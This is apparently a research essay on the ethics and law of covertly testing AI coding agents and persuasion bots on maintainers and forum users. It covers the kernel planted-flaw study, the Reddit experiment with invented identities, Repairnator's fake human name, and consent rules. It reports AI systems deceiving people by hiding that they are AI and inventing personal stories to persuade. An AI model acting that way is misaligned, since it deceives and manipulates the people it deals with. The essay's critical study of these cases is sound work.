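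Rahman, Begoug and Shihab measured how long 648,959 lines of agent and human code lasted before somebody changed them. When every pull request counted equally, the rate of change was 17% lower for agent lines than for human lines in the same projects. But the rates did not differ in the first two weeks, and the overall difference was not significant when every line counted equally.

These findings are compatible, because agents can introduce somewhat more bugs while most of their code stays untouched. Untouched code may still contain defects that nobody has found, as Rahman, Begoug and Shihab point out. The evidence that merged agent code isn't disposable is stronger than the evidence that a merge certifies quality.

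### Bounty payments and forum replies

A bounty payment is usually better evidence than a merge that a submission is correct, because triagers normally try to reproduce the flaw first, so an incorrect report should rarely earn a payment. But correct reports may often earn nothing too, either because the flaw is a duplicate or because the programme doesn't pay for reports, as is now the case at curl.

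Forum replies are weaker evidence of quality. A delta on r/changemyview comes close to measuring persuasion, but it doesn't show that the winning argument was true. Silence is harder to interpret than a rejection, because a reader may have disagreed, lost interest or never seen the comment.

An evaluator can probably learn more from a decision when a mistake would hurt whoever makes it. A company loses money if it pays for a false report, and a maintainer who merges bad code may have to maintain it for years. A forum member loses almost nothing by awarding a delta to a bad argument.

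### When is a live decision worth having?

An evaluator can answer many questions without sending anything to anyone. AIDev contains 2.7 million agent requests, ample data for studying how projects have treated agents so far. To learn whether a fix makes software faster, it is better to run it than to check whether somebody merged it. The re-runs of rejected fixes in *Merged, Not Measured* took at most 30 minutes each.

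Arranged review works better for questions that need human judgement, such as whether code is readable. Several people can judge the same patch, and the evaluator can estimate s and f by mixing in work already known to be good or bad. Doing this covertly in a live venue would mean sending maintainers patches known to be bad, as Wu and Lu did.

People who judge a patch in an arranged review don't have to maintain it afterwards, and an archive contains nothing about an unreleased agent. A live decision adds the most when other checks have already shown that a new agent's work is sound and the evaluator wants to know whether a particular project will accept and keep it.

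Maintainers can consent to a test that uses their real acceptance decisions. *Merged, Not Measured* proposes one in which maintainers agree to receive the same improvement in two forms, one that mainly removes code and one that mainly adds it. Only sending work without asking can measure how projects respond to unrequested work from a new agent. That response is useful to know, but it is a poor measure of how good the agent is.

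## Are the people who judge the work research subjects, in ethics rules and in law?

A maintainer who reviews a covert test submission fits the main American definition of a research subject fairly well, but this often makes no practical difference. The rules that use this definition apply mostly to federally funded research, so many companies fall outside them. Ethics boards have also decided that some studies involved no human subjects, and those studies went on to anger or frighten the people they affected. The European Union's AI law requires consent for some real-world tests, but that requirement doesn't cover ordinary coding agents.

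The American definition of a research subject comes from the Common Rule, a policy on research with people that many federal agencies share. The Department of Health and Human Services publishes a readable copy, *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). A board would work through it roughly in the order below.

### Does a test make the maintainer a subject?

The rule applies only to research, meaning a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". Testing and evaluation can count as research. A company that sends out a few patches to find faults in its own product might argue that it isn't doing research. That argument is weaker if the company publishes its merge rate as evidence of what AI can do.

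A human subject is a living individual "about whom" an investigator obtains information by intervening or interacting with the person, and then uses or analyses it. A person is also a human subject if the investigator obtains or uses private information about them that can identify them. Interaction includes any communication between the investigator and the person, and intervention includes manipulating the person's surroundings for research purposes.

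Sending a pull request and recording the reply looks like interaction, even if a program wrote the message. It is harder to show that private information is involved, because most code review is public.

Researchers often point out that they collected no personal data, as Wu and Lu did about the kernel study. This addresses only the second way of becoming a subject. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) joins the two ways with "or", and the first doesn't require the information to be private or to identify anyone. The dispute is therefore over whether a maintainer's decision is information about the maintainer or only about the code, because the rule doesn't explain the phrase "about whom".

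### When does "we study the code, not the person" work?

The argument holds when the person only supplies facts about something else. An evaluator who asks a maintainer which versions of Java a project supports learns about the project, and would get the same answer from anyone who knew it. It also holds when an evaluator runs a patch to see whether it makes the software faster, since nobody else is involved.

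It fails when the result depends on how a particular person reacts. A merge decision depends on the patch and on the reviewer's standards, attention and opinion of the sender. That is presumably why crewAI merged a developer's two-line deletion but had not merged an identical earlier one from Devin.

Insisting on secrecy further weakens the argument that maintainers are not research subjects, as it did for the Minnesota researchers. The best scientific reason for a covert test is to learn how a project responds to unrequested work, which is also the best reason to treat its maintainers as subjects.

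The people in the Reddit experiment were much more clearly research subjects, because its whole purpose was to change what individuals thought. But the University of Minnesota's ethics board ruled that the kernel study was not human-subjects research. Later in 2021, a study of websites showed how much an ethics board can miss when it makes such a ruling.

### The Princeton-Radboud emails

In a study unrelated to AI testing, Teixeira, Mayer and Acar, computer scientists at Princeton University and Radboud University in the Netherlands, examined how websites handled two privacy laws, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). Both laws let people ask what data an organisation holds about them. Few websites explain how they handle these requests, so the team built an automated system to find websites' contact addresses and email them questions.

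The system chose what to send each website based on its confidence that it had found the right address. Below a certain level, it sent nothing. At a higher level it sent questions that described the study, and at a still higher level it sent one or several emails that simulated inquiries from real users. The websites that made their privacy contacts easiest to find were therefore the most likely to be deceived.

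Some recipients learned who was asking. An email from Princeton University (2021) to the notmuch software project on 14 December began by naming the university and the study. But emails from invented people had been going out since at least April, when a spam-tracking website listed them in *“Questions About GDPR Data Access Process” Spam from Virginia* (2021).

One simulated inquiry, supposedly from a resident of Nice, asked for a reply "at most within 45 days of this email, as required by" a section of California's civil code, according to MediaPost's *Princeton Apologizes For Controversial 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study*. The deadline seems to have been both alarming and wrong. The spam tracker was told that the equivalent GDPR deadline applied only to requests for data, and the emails included a statement that they were not data requests.

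The owner of a hobby website describes receiving such an email in *Dealing with Princeton's flawed privacy research*. He thought the sender seemed to be gathering information before deciding whether to sue, and he dreaded having to defend a personal project in court. His site had ranked no higher than about 350,000th on the list of popular websites that the team used. Jeff Kosseff, who teaches cybersecurity law at the US Naval Academy, told MediaPost that a friend who ran a non-profit was "terrified" by the email she received, although the California law doesn't apply to non-profits. Kosseff, who had practised privacy law for more than a decade, said even he would need to do some research before answering.

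Nobody seems to have added up the cost. The number of recipients was unclear at the time, and the reports of companies hiring lawyers are second-hand. The study may also have harmed people who never got an email. The law firm Mishcon de Reya suggested in *Data ethics concerns halt academic study into subject access requests* that it may have made it harder for the public to use their rights under these laws. A website owner who has answered a fake inquiry might well ignore a real one later.

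Princeton's ethics board saw an application that detailed the methods and determined that the study was not human-subjects research. The team explained that it was studying website policies and practices, and that the emails didn't ask for information that could identify anyone. This is the same argument as "we study the code, not the person", applied to websites. *FLOSS developers and open web activists are people too* objects that the team wrote of contacting "websites" as if nobody had to read the emails. The essay compares this with the Minnesota researchers' claim that they were studying the patching process.

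The team's reasoning is plausible for a large company, where an employee looks up the privacy policy and reports it. It is much less plausible for a hobby site, whose owner may never have thought about the law. The "policy" is then whatever that one person decides after reading the email. The hobbyist considered the data corrupted beyond repair for this reason, since many recipients had probably made up a policy only because they were asked for one.

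The team stopped sending emails on 15 December. Jonathan Mayer, the principal investigator, apologised three days later and accepted responsibility, but still planned to publish the results. By the following Tuesday he had changed his mind and promised to delete every response, as MediaPost's *Princeton To Delete Data From Botched 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study* reported. The team also wrote to recipients. On 28 December, the Princeton Privacy Study (2021) told the Privoxy software project that the earlier email was research, apologised and asked the project to disregard it.

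This response was faster and more complete than the one in Minnesota. The individual messages were especially useful because some people might still have been worrying about a lawsuit. Kosseff also wanted Princeton to repay the legal fees of individuals and non-profits, which Mayer's list of remedies did not include.

A false report of a critical security flaw might frighten people in this way, though a code patch is unlikely to. Evaluators who send such reports should expect some recipients to stop all other work to deal with them.

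### Could a board exempt the test or waive consent?

If a board accepts that maintainers are subjects, the evaluator needs their informed consent unless an exemption or a waiver applies. One exemption that might apply covers "benign behavioral interventions", such as having adults solve puzzles or play an online game. These must be brief, harmless and unlikely to have a significant lasting effect, and the investigator must have no reason to think people will find them offensive or embarrassing.

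A covert test doesn't qualify for this exemption, however benign it is, because subjects must agree to take part beforehand. If the study involves deception, they must also be told before agreeing that they will be unaware of its nature or purpose, or misled about it. Repairnator's use of an invented engineer would not have qualified. The exemption could cover a study in which a project agrees to receive some disguised AI patches over the next six months, provided the individual reviewers agree too.

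Another exemption covers secondary research with publicly available information. Researchers who only read old pull requests fall within it, if the rule applies to them at all. *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* (Rahman, Akter and colleagues, 2026), for example, used existing records to analyse 14,234 stalled pull requests and 164,562 review comments from 19 projects. An evaluator who sends a new patch and reads the public reply is in a different position, because the reply exists only because of the test.

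Metcalf (2016) argues that combining public data with other datasets can put individuals and communities at serious risk. For example, a ranking of named maintainers by how easily AI code gets past them would show attackers whom to approach.

A covert test therefore needs a waiver, which only the board can grant. The board has to find and document that the study meets five conditions:

| Condition for waiving consent | How it applies to a covert test of a coding agent |
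|---|---|
| The study poses no more than minimal risk to the subjects | Plausible for a few harmless patches; doubtful for planted flaws or false security alarms |
| The study could not practicably be done without the waiver | Plausible if the evaluator needs reactions to unannounced work; not if an arranged review would answer the question |
| Any identifiable private information has to be in identifiable form for the study to be practicable | Rarely a problem, because the evaluator can remove names |
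| The waiver will not harm the subjects' rights and welfare | Disputed, especially if a project bans such submissions or its reviewers are unpaid |
| Subjects get further information afterwards, whenever appropriate | Easy to meet, since the evaluator knows where it sent everything |

Minimal risk means the expected harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or routine examinations. The board has to consider the whole study, even though an evaluator could fairly say that maintainers deal with unwanted patches every week. A test that takes 700 hours of volunteers' time, as in the curl example, is well outside anyone's ordinary week.

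The second condition, that secrecy be a practical necessity, is probably the hardest to meet. Avoiding the trouble of asking for consent is not enough. Even if an evaluator needs to know how strangers treat an unfamiliar bot, the board could let researchers leave out some of the usual details, so that maintainers could agree to a test without learning which submissions belonged to it.

Even a careful board could overlook much of what worries maintainers, because it only has to minimise risks to subjects. People who install software with a planted flaw are not subjects, and neither are contributors whose genuine patches wait behind the test submissions. The rule does require researchers to report unanticipated problems that involve risks "to subjects or others", but by then somebody may already have been harmed.

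Still, these conditions are sensible. The problem in the Minnesota and Princeton cases was that nobody had to apply them once the review boards had decided that the studies did not involve human subjects.

### A study that disclosed itself without asking for consent

Programmers answer one another's questions on the website Stack Overflow, and people often improve the answers later. In *An empirical study of Java code improvements based on Stack Overflow answer edits*, Wiratsin, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2026) searched 10,673 open-source Java projects for outdated code that resembled an early version of an answer, then offered some of the projects the improved version. People on Stack Overflow had written the improvements, so this was not a test of AI.

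The team sent 57 pull requests. Projects accepted 12, merging eight directly and making equivalent changes in response to the other four. They closed five without adopting the change. When the team wrote up the results, three were under discussion and 37 were still waiting for a review.

An ethics board at Mahidol University in Thailand approved the study by Wiratsin and colleagues. They write in their ethics statement that they analysed public answers and code and collected no personally identifiable information, "so informed consent was not applicable". Yet they disclosed the study's purpose and ethics approval in every pull request.

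The Common Rule doesn't govern this study unless a US agency was involved, but its definition of a human subject is a useful check on the team's reason for not seeking consent. That reason fits the part of the study in which the team only read existing material, but not the pull requests, which were messages to people whose answers became results. Wiratsin and colleagues conclude that developers perceived the recommendations as useful, which is a finding about developers. They also quote two maintainers' reasons for saying no and list every pull request by project and number, so a reader can easily find out who wrote the replies.

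In practice, though, they treated maintainers better than their ethics statement required. A maintainer who opened one of these requests could see that it was research and close it before spending much time on it. That choice was real but fell short of informed consent.

Some maintainers were happy to help. The owner of Bouncy Castle, a widely used cryptography library, thanked the team for a suggestion and made the change in his own way. The team then proposed seven similar changes, and he accepted them all. He later turned down a different request but wrote that he would be interested to see what else they came up with. Wiratsin and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure may have influenced maintainers' decisions. They had no undisclosed requests for comparison, so the size of any effect is unknown.

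### Who falls outside these rules?

The Common Rule covers research that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. A company that pays for a test of its own coding agent will normally fall outside it, however many maintainers it contacts. Many universities choose to apply similar standards to research without federal money, but a company has to seek out an independent review, as Sakana AI did when it worked with the University of British Columbia's ethics board.

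Oddly, the requirements can differ even when the maintainer does the same work. A doctoral student with a federal grant may need a board's ruling before sending five patches, while a company with far more money and a commercial interest in the outcome can send a thousand without asking anybody.

The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, fills one of the gaps for computing research. It takes three principles from the 1979 Belmont Report, the basis for the Common Rule: respect for persons, beneficence (avoiding harm and doing good) and justice. It adds a fourth, respect for law and the public interest. Under the report, researchers should also identify everyone a study might affect, because a computer experiment can harm people who have no contact with the researchers.

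In a test of a coding agent, that would include the software's users and the contributors waiting in the queue. It also makes the argument over "about whom" matter less. The kernel paper's programme committee, for instance, could fault the study without settling that question.

But the Menlo Report is guidance and has no legal force of its own. Conferences can enforce it on academics by rejecting their papers, but not on a company that announces its results in a blog post.

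### What the EU AI Act adds

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies to companies regardless of who funds them. It generally exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market, but not real-world testing. At first sight, this makes it a better fit for tests on maintainers than the Common Rule.

Article 60 sets conditions for testing high-risk AI systems in the real world outside a regulatory sandbox (a supervised environment for trying out new systems). Among other things, the developer needs a testing plan that the authorities have approved, and must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Article 61 also requires the developer to get participants' informed consent. Before they take part, the developer must tell them what the test is for, how long it will last, and that they can refuse or withdraw without being disadvantaged. The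 developer must also date and document their consent and give them a copy.

Those terms would protect a maintainer well, but they apply only to a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, education, credit and policing, and fixing bugs in open-source software is not on it. The list does include systems intended to influence how people vote, so a persuasion experiment could come closer to being covered than a coding test, depending on its purpose.

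An amending law known as the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, also delayed the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported that month. The delay makes little difference to coding agents, since the duties wouldn't cover most of them.

Article 50 is more relevant because it requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is already obvious. This duty is separate from the high-risk duties, and the Act's original timetable applied it from 2 August 2026. A coding agent that opens its own pull requests and argues with reviewers under a human name would be hard to reconcile with this duty. But if an employee reads the agent's patch and submits it personally, the agent arguably never interacts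 with the maintainer.

Even where Article 50 applies, it requires disclosure only that AI is involved. An evaluator could clearly label an account as a bot and still send unrequested patches to hundreds of projects and record every reply without telling anyone that a test was under way.

Suppose a Californian company does this with its own money. The Common Rule doesn't apply, and neither do the EU's consent requirements, even if many of the maintainers live in Europe. The bot label probably satisfies Article 50. European data protection law may limit what the company can store about named people, but it wouldn't give a project the right to be asked before the first patch arrives. Only the project's own rules are likely to address that directly.

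## Can testing people without their consent be justified?

It may be legal for a company to send test patches to hundreds of volunteers without telling them, but it may still be wrong. Social scientists have argued about this for decades because many of them run field experiments, in which they change something in people's ordinary surroundings and record the response. *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research* traces the practice in political science to the mid-1920s, when an investigator sent voting information to randomly chosen districts of Chicago. Some of the arguments for field experiments are good, and much the same arguments apply to covertly testing code projects and forums.

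### Does an open invitation imply consent?

One argument for testing people without asking them is that they have already invited work from strangers. Open-source projects publish instructions for contributors, companies advertise bug bounties, and r/changemyview asks strangers to argue with its members. A maintainer knows that some patches come from students who want practice or from people padding a CV, and judges the code without asking about motives. On this view, an evaluator is one more contributor with a private motive, and the maintainer agreed to judge the evaluator's work by opening the project to everybody.

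This is largely right about sending work, because a sound, honestly described patch doesn't wrong anyone merely because the sender is curious about the reply. But the invitation has conditions. Matplotlib wants a human contributor who understands the code, and r/changemyview bans undisclosed AI comments, so an evaluator who ignores those rules can't use the invitation to justify the test.

A project that invites contributions hasn't invited anyone to study its reviewers. Reviewers expect the sender to use their comments to improve the patch, and would be surprised to learn that a stranger was measuring their vigilance. *Revisiting Ethics in Correspondence Testing* (Zschirnt, 2016) mentions mystery shopping, in which people pose as customers to check a shop's service, as a familiar kind of covert research. The shop assistants don't know about the visit, but their employer has usually commissioned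 it, whereas nobody at the Linux kernel or r/changemyview had commissioned the research done there.

### Can a useful contribution wrong anyone?

The geowebcache developer had a broken build, got a fix from Repairnator and said thank you. A defender of testing without consent might say that if the work is sound, the developer benefits from it, and that it would be odd to turn down working software because it is also part of a test.

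Evaluators often don't know whether the work is useful, since the test is meant to find that out. The argument that useful work justifies the test is stronger when other checks have already shown that the work is sound, but even then it justifies only sending the work, not hiding where it came from. A good fix is still good if the description says that an AI wrote it and that researchers are recording the outcome. The owner of Bouncy Castle knew that the suggestions he received came from a study, and he accepted eight of them.

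The secrecy helps only the evaluator, who has also decided alone that the fix is a fair exchange for the maintainer's work.

### Attackers don't ask for permission

The case for secrecy is stronger when the test imitates an attack. Saboteurs and propagandists give no warning, so a community that has faced only announced tests can't be sure how it would cope. Even the invented life stories in the Reddit experiment fit this argument, because a propagandist would also pose as a rape survivor if it worked. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at the University of Oxford, told Ho that high social value can justify deception in research, so the idea is within mainstream ethics.

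But knowledge can justify such a test only if it is new and reaches the people who need it. Kernel maintainers already knew that careful reviewers miss bugs. The Zurich team's draft didn't mention the invented identities, so the public learned about the most alarming tactic from the moderators' complaint.

A reader commenting under Retraction Watch's report suggested another defence, that the forum might already have been so full of automated manipulation that the study added little. The same reasoning would excuse anyone who posted more propaganda there. A drill can still surprise reviewers even if a few leaders approve it beforehand.

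### Would asking first ruin the result?

The Zurich team wrote that "an unaware setting was necessary" because people behave differently when forewarned, which must be true for some questions. But even if the researchers couldn't have obtained this finding with consent, they would still have to show that it was worth obtaining without consent.

Crabtree and Dhima, in *Auditing ethics*, argue that anyone weighing the ethics of a covert study must also weigh what other methods would reveal. One way to write this, with V for the value of what a study teaches and C for everything it costs other people, is:

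V(covert) − V(open) > C(covert) − C(open)

The benefit of a covert study is only what it adds to the best open study. If the programme committee was right that researchers could have learned as much from a simulation at less risk, the kernel study had no added benefit to weigh against its harm, however much one values security. The Reddit experiment was easier to justify in principle because it needed people who didn't suspect they were being tested, but it lost much of that advantage because its comparison with human comments was flawed.

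Asking can also fail simply because people say no. The moderators of r/changemyview said they would have refused. Another commenter under Retraction Watch's report wrote that an expected refusal "is never an acceptable reason for failing to obtain consent". If researchers may skip asking whenever they expect people to say no, consent protects only people who would have agreed anyway.

### How small costs add up

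A single test may take 15 minutes of a maintainer's time, and most people would forgive that. But if 12 teams each ran one test in the same week, a maintainer with three hours a week for a project would lose all of that time.

The Zurich researchers argued that their 10 to 15 posts a day were negligible beside the forum's 7,000. A hundred teams posting at that rate would add 1,000 to 1,500 posts a day, about 13% to 18% of the new total. Members would then have good reason to doubt every reply, including those written by people.

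Covert tests also use up the trust they depend on. Zschirnt describes a German team that tested employers with fake job applications and decided not to tell them afterwards, partly because the method might stop working if it became too well known. That worry is sensible, but it also means that each team that gets caught makes it harder for the next team, and for honest newcomers, to be trusted.

A team could limit its own test and still not know how many others were under way. The people who run the venue are best placed to keep count, but covert testers don't tell them about their tests.

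### Is harmless deception still wrong?

Many philosophers would object to testing people without their consent even if the test wasted no time, upset nobody and stayed secret for ever. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* summarises Stéphane Baele's 2013 survey of such objections, including one from Immanuel Kant that people should not be treated merely as means to somebody else's ends. Kerasidou similarly told Ho that consent matters because it "underpins respect for persons".

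In the Repairnator study, for example, the project owners who wrote feedback for Luc Esape might not have done so had they known that he was a bot. The false name denied them that choice, even if the feedback took only a few minutes to write and they never minded.

Researchers sometimes defend testing people without their consent by saying that the participants were happy about it afterwards. Stanley Milgram did so in the 1960s, after the psychologist Diana Baumrind objected to the "indignities" suffered by people in his experiments, whom he had told to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. He cited surveys in which most participants said they were glad to have taken part, and psychiatrists' reports that none had come to harm. *Shock Treatment* argues that he won them over only by convincing them that causing suffering was acceptable in the name of scientific progress.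 Approval given after the researcher has explained the study's value is a poor substitute for a choice beforehand.

Some deceptions are worse than others. Putting a false name on a working patch is a minor lie, whereas inventing a childhood rape to win an argument exploits the reader's sympathy. A ban on all lies in research would be too strict, because it would rule out some of the most useful field experiments.

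### Are maintainers like the employers in discrimination audits?

In a discrimination audit, researchers apply for the same job or home as two equally qualified people who differ only in a trait such as apparent ethnicity. In the written version, both applicants are fictitious. An employer who knew about the test would treat both applicants fairly during it. A rejected applicant can rarely prove discrimination from one refusal.

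Discrimination audits have produced important results. Riach and Rich, in *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place*, report that audits in Australia, Europe and North America found rates of employment discrimination above 25% against non-white applicants. Governments run audits too. The UK Parliament conducted the first known significant one in the late 1960s, according to Times Higher Education's *Sending politicians fake emails is sometimes necessary*. American courts, as quoted by Zschirnt, have called the deception "a relatively small price to pay to defeat racial discrimination".

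According to Zschirnt, Riach and Rich (2004), in *Deceptive Field Experiments of Discrimination*, justify deceiving employers and landlords because lying is already common in these markets, discrimination does great harm, the test causes little inconvenience, and no other method gives such accurate evidence. Zschirnt adds an older argument by Frank Bovenkerk that hiring is not an entirely private matter and the law already forbids employers to discriminate.

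Most of the justification doesn't apply to volunteer maintainers, although they resemble employers in that they advertise for submissions and their decisions can affect a newcomer's career. Open-source projects depend on contributors being honest about their work, so the claim that everybody lies anyway is much weaker there. No law obliges a volunteer to accept a stranger's patch, and rejecting one doesn't deprive anybody of a home or a wage.

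The beneficiaries also differ. Audits protect people with little power from those with more. When a company tests its coding agent on volunteers, the company is usually the more powerful side and also gets the results.

Some tests of maintainers would be much closer to an audit. Researchers might send equally good patches under names that suggest different sexes or nationalities, to see whether a project treats some contributors unfairly. They would be studying how maintainers use their power over contributors, in the contributors' interest. A large company's bug bounty is closer to an employer than a volunteer project is, because it has paid staff and asks strangers for work on commercial terms. Outsiders would have a fair reason to find out whether it routinely refused to pay for valid reports.

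Even in audits, researchers usually limit the burden on a company by testing it only once, sending it two or three applications and quickly declining any interview. Rolf Nygren, a law professor who assessed two Swedish proposals for such audits, still recommended rejecting both because employers risked financial loss and damage to their reputations.

An experiment can affect people other than employers. In *Ethics in field experimentation*, McDermott and Hatemi (2020) criticise studies that put people in harm's way, including people the researchers didn't mean to manipulate. They propose a new principle, "respect for wider communities", according to Brown University's *Ethics in Field Experimentation* (2020), which mentions interventions that affect elections or incite uprisings. A code test rarely has such serious effects, but the principle applies to users who install a faulty patch. It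 applies even better to the Reddit experiment, where the researchers counted only whether the original poster changed their mind, although anyone could read the false testimony and believe it.

### How much should public anger count?

The anger that followed the kernel study and the Reddit experiment may not show that the researchers did wrong, because people sometimes object to an experiment even when they accept both of the options it compares. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies of such reactions. In one, people read about a hospital director who wanted doctors to follow a safety checklist. Some read that he had it printed on the doctors' badges, others that he put it on posters, and others that he ran an experiment to compare the two. On a five-point scale of appropriateness, the badges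 scored 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

Yet every patient in the experiment would have got one of the two treatments people found acceptable. In the four studies for which Meyer and colleagues sorted the comments, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that patients had not agreed to it or heard about it. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy raised this objection, though nothing suggested that the director had asked those patients either.

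In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) doubted that people dislike experiments as such. If a test gave people a dessert containing either dairy or peanuts, and 30% couldn't eat one while a different 30% couldn't eat the other, 60% would object to the test even if nobody objected to experiments. The aversion disappeared when they reanalysed seven of the scenarios by comparing the experiment with each person's less-preferred policy. The experiments scored 3.48 on average and the less-preferred policies 3.44.

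In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (2020), Heck, Chabris and colleagues then had 1,955 people rate both policies and the experiment. About 24% objected to the experiment but to neither policy, and Dietvorst and colleagues' explanation can't account for those objections. But 37% ranked the experiment as the best of the three options. So some people seem to dislike experiments themselves, though many people don't share that dislike.

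This dislike can't explain the anger at the two covert studies, because it concerns experiments whose individual parts people accept. Kernel developers would have objected to deliberately faulty patches from anyone, and r/changemyview had already banned undisclosed AI comments. Dietvorst and colleagues similarly think people condemned experiments by Facebook and the dating site OkCupid for what they contained, such as lies about how well two users matched.

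The research better supports secretly sending sound patches that follow a project's rules. *Critical Condition*, a study of corporate experiments, found that people accepted an experiment if they accepted every policy in it, even when it involved deception and no consent. Some of the anger at a harmless covert test might be little more than discomfort with the word "experiment". But the participants were rating imaginary cases and had not lost time or felt betrayed themselves.

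Opinion surveys can't settle the ethics. *Toward a Separate Ethics of Political Field Experiments* objects that they reveal people's intuitions without developing principles for weighing them. People's anger about a test is useful evidence that they have lost trust or would have refused to take part, but their silence is much weaker evidence that they approve, since they may never have discovered the test.

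### Can a community's leaders consent for its members?

Getting the leaders' agreement would solve several of these problems, because leaders know the rules, can limit how many tests run at a time, and can keep a test secret from the people who judge the submissions. Wu and Lu came to favour asking leaders after their own study went wrong.

Leaders can reasonably consent to some tests on their members' behalf. The head of a code project who decides which patches get reviewed can let a few test patches into the queue, much as a manager can hire a mystery shopper. It is harder to see how a forum moderator could agree, on a member's behalf, to let a model guess her ethnicity and invent a life story to influence her. She accepted the moderators' authority over the discussion, but that authority doesn't extend to her private characteristics or to experiments on her beliefs.

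Leaders' approval may be enough for a test that adds a little to a community's ordinary work, but it can't replace individual consent to something intrusive. Their refusal should carry more weight than their approval, because an evaluator can hardly claim that members would have agreed to a test their leaders rejected.

Members can also have a say in a study without learning its details. The commenter who rejected expected refusals as a justification cites the ethicist Sissela Bok, who argued that people can consent to a type of secret plan even when the particular plan has to stay secret. A forum could ask its members whether they would ever accept deceptive posts for research, and under what limits. The commenter suspected that most members of r/changemyview would say no, but thought the researchers could have tried asking.

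A platform's owner is a weaker representative, because a company such as Reddit has commercial interests that its users don't share. In *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media*, Straub and Burton (2025) propose giving researchers, platforms and users a part in governing social media experiments. They note that earlier calls for new ethical guidelines have not had a lasting effect.

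### When would the case for covert testing succeed?

The best case would be a question that matters to people outside the evaluator's team and that no open study could answer nearly as well. The test itself would need to be harmless and small. Either the community's leaders would have agreed to it, or, as in an audit, it would examine how people use their power over others, and an independent board would have approved it. The kernel study and the Reddit experiment fall well short:

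| Condition | Kernel study | Reddit experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is important and not already known | Partly; maintainers knew that reviewers miss bugs | Yes |
| The design can answer the question | No; it produced three ambiguous cases | No; chance did not decide whether a human or an AI replied |
| An open study would teach much less | No, in the programme committee's view | Possibly |
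| The submissions would be acceptable outside a study | No; they contained planted flaws | No; they broke the rules and used invented lives |
| The burden would stay small if others did the same | No; more planted flaws would mean more suspicion and rechecking | No; members could no longer assume that they were talking to people |
| Leaders agreed, or the test examined power over others with a board's approval | No | No; the moderators would have refused |
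| The researchers told participants afterwards | No | Partly; they told the moderators, who told the members |

Repairnator came closer to being justified than either, because its team sent only a few patches, all for builds that had really failed. The team had less excuse for inventing Luc Esape, because it could have asked some projects beforehand to accept a few disguised patches, and the developers would still have judged each one without knowing that a bot had written it.

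## Does telling reviewers about the test spoil the measurement?

The Minnesota and Zurich researchers both said that asking first would have ruined their results. That can be true, but maintainers can agree to a test and still judge each patch without knowing who or what wrote it. An evaluator could ask them for permission in January, send them a mixture of human and AI patches in spring, and reveal in summer which were which.

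### Four facts an evaluator can disclose

An evaluator can disclose or withhold each of these facts separately:

| Fact | Does consent require it? | What disclosing it might change |
|---|---|---|
| A study is running | Yes | Reviewers may take more care than usual |
| Some items are AI-made | Yes, if reviewers might object to AI work | Reviewers may become suspicious of every item |
| Which items are AI-made | No | Reviewers may hold those items to a different standard |
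| What the study measures | Not in detail | Reviewers may concentrate on whatever earns them a good score |

Maintainers can consent without knowing which patches are AI-written, just as patients in a drug trial can agree to take either the drug or a placebo without knowing which they will get. A maintainer who has agreed to review some AI patches has agreed to review each of them.

The evaluator can usually disclose the fourth fact later if reviewers know that something is being withheld, as under the Common Rule's exemption for harmless experiments. But the evaluator can't withhold anything that would have changed a reviewer's decision to take part. If the study will count the bugs that reviewers miss, telling them what kind of study is running includes telling them that it is about them as well as the code.

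In Sakana AI's workshop test, reviewers were told the first two facts but not the third. Repairnator's team and the Zurich researchers told people none of the four facts until afterwards.

Blinding can also break a project's rules. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects they examined. About half of those policies required contributors to disclose AI use. An evaluator can legitimately send an unlabelled AI patch to a project with this requirement only if the project first agrees to suspend it for the study.

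### Do reviewers judge AI-made work differently?

There is evidence that reviewers judge AI work differently when it is labelled, which gives evaluators a reason to hide its origin. *Bots Don’t Mind Waiting, Do They?* (Wyrich, Ghit and colleagues, 2021) analysed 20.6 million pull requests from January 2019 to May 2020. Projects merged 37% of bots' requests and 73% of humans'. People took an average of 12.3 hours to respond to a bot's request and 13 minutes to a human's, although the bots' changes were smaller.

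These figures don't show that maintainers are prejudiced against bots. Most of the bots' requests updated a dependency, a piece of outside code that a project relies on, while the human requests were more varied. Some bots also close their own requests when a newer update makes them obsolete, and those requests count as unmerged. The human requests that were merged took 14 minutes on average, which suggests that many came from insiders whose colleagues were expecting them. Wyrich and colleagues say they can describe the gap but not explain it.

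An openly identified bot can do well with a team that has agreed to work with it. In *Perception and Acceptance of an Autonomous Refactoring Bot* (2020), Wyrich and three other researchers report running a bot that tidied up code in a student team for 41 days. The team accepted ten of its 14 pull requests and rejected none. The other four were still open at the end, partly because few people felt responsible for reviewing them. Nobody was responsible for chasing reviewers either, so the bot's requests could wait for weeks.

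More recent evidence about AI comes from the October 2026 survey of 239 practitioners, in which AI authorship was not a categorical reason to reject a pull request. A companion paper, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, shows that it still matters. The respondents answered matched questions about human-made and AI-made requests:

| Response | Human-made | AI-made |
|---|---|---|
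| Would block approval if some uncertainty remained | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would pause if it was unclear who owned the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |
| Would accept their own reasoning through critical cases as enough evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |

About 65% also said they initially trusted AI-made requests less. But these are reports of what people think they do. Asking someone about human and AI code side by side may also encourage them to find a difference.

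Experiments that change only the label give better evidence of its effect, and their results are mixed. Rahman and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Huang and others in which 37 students reviewed code labelled as the work of a man, a woman or a machine. The students accepted code with the machine label slightly less often, but the supposed machine was an automated repair tool rather than a modern AI agent.

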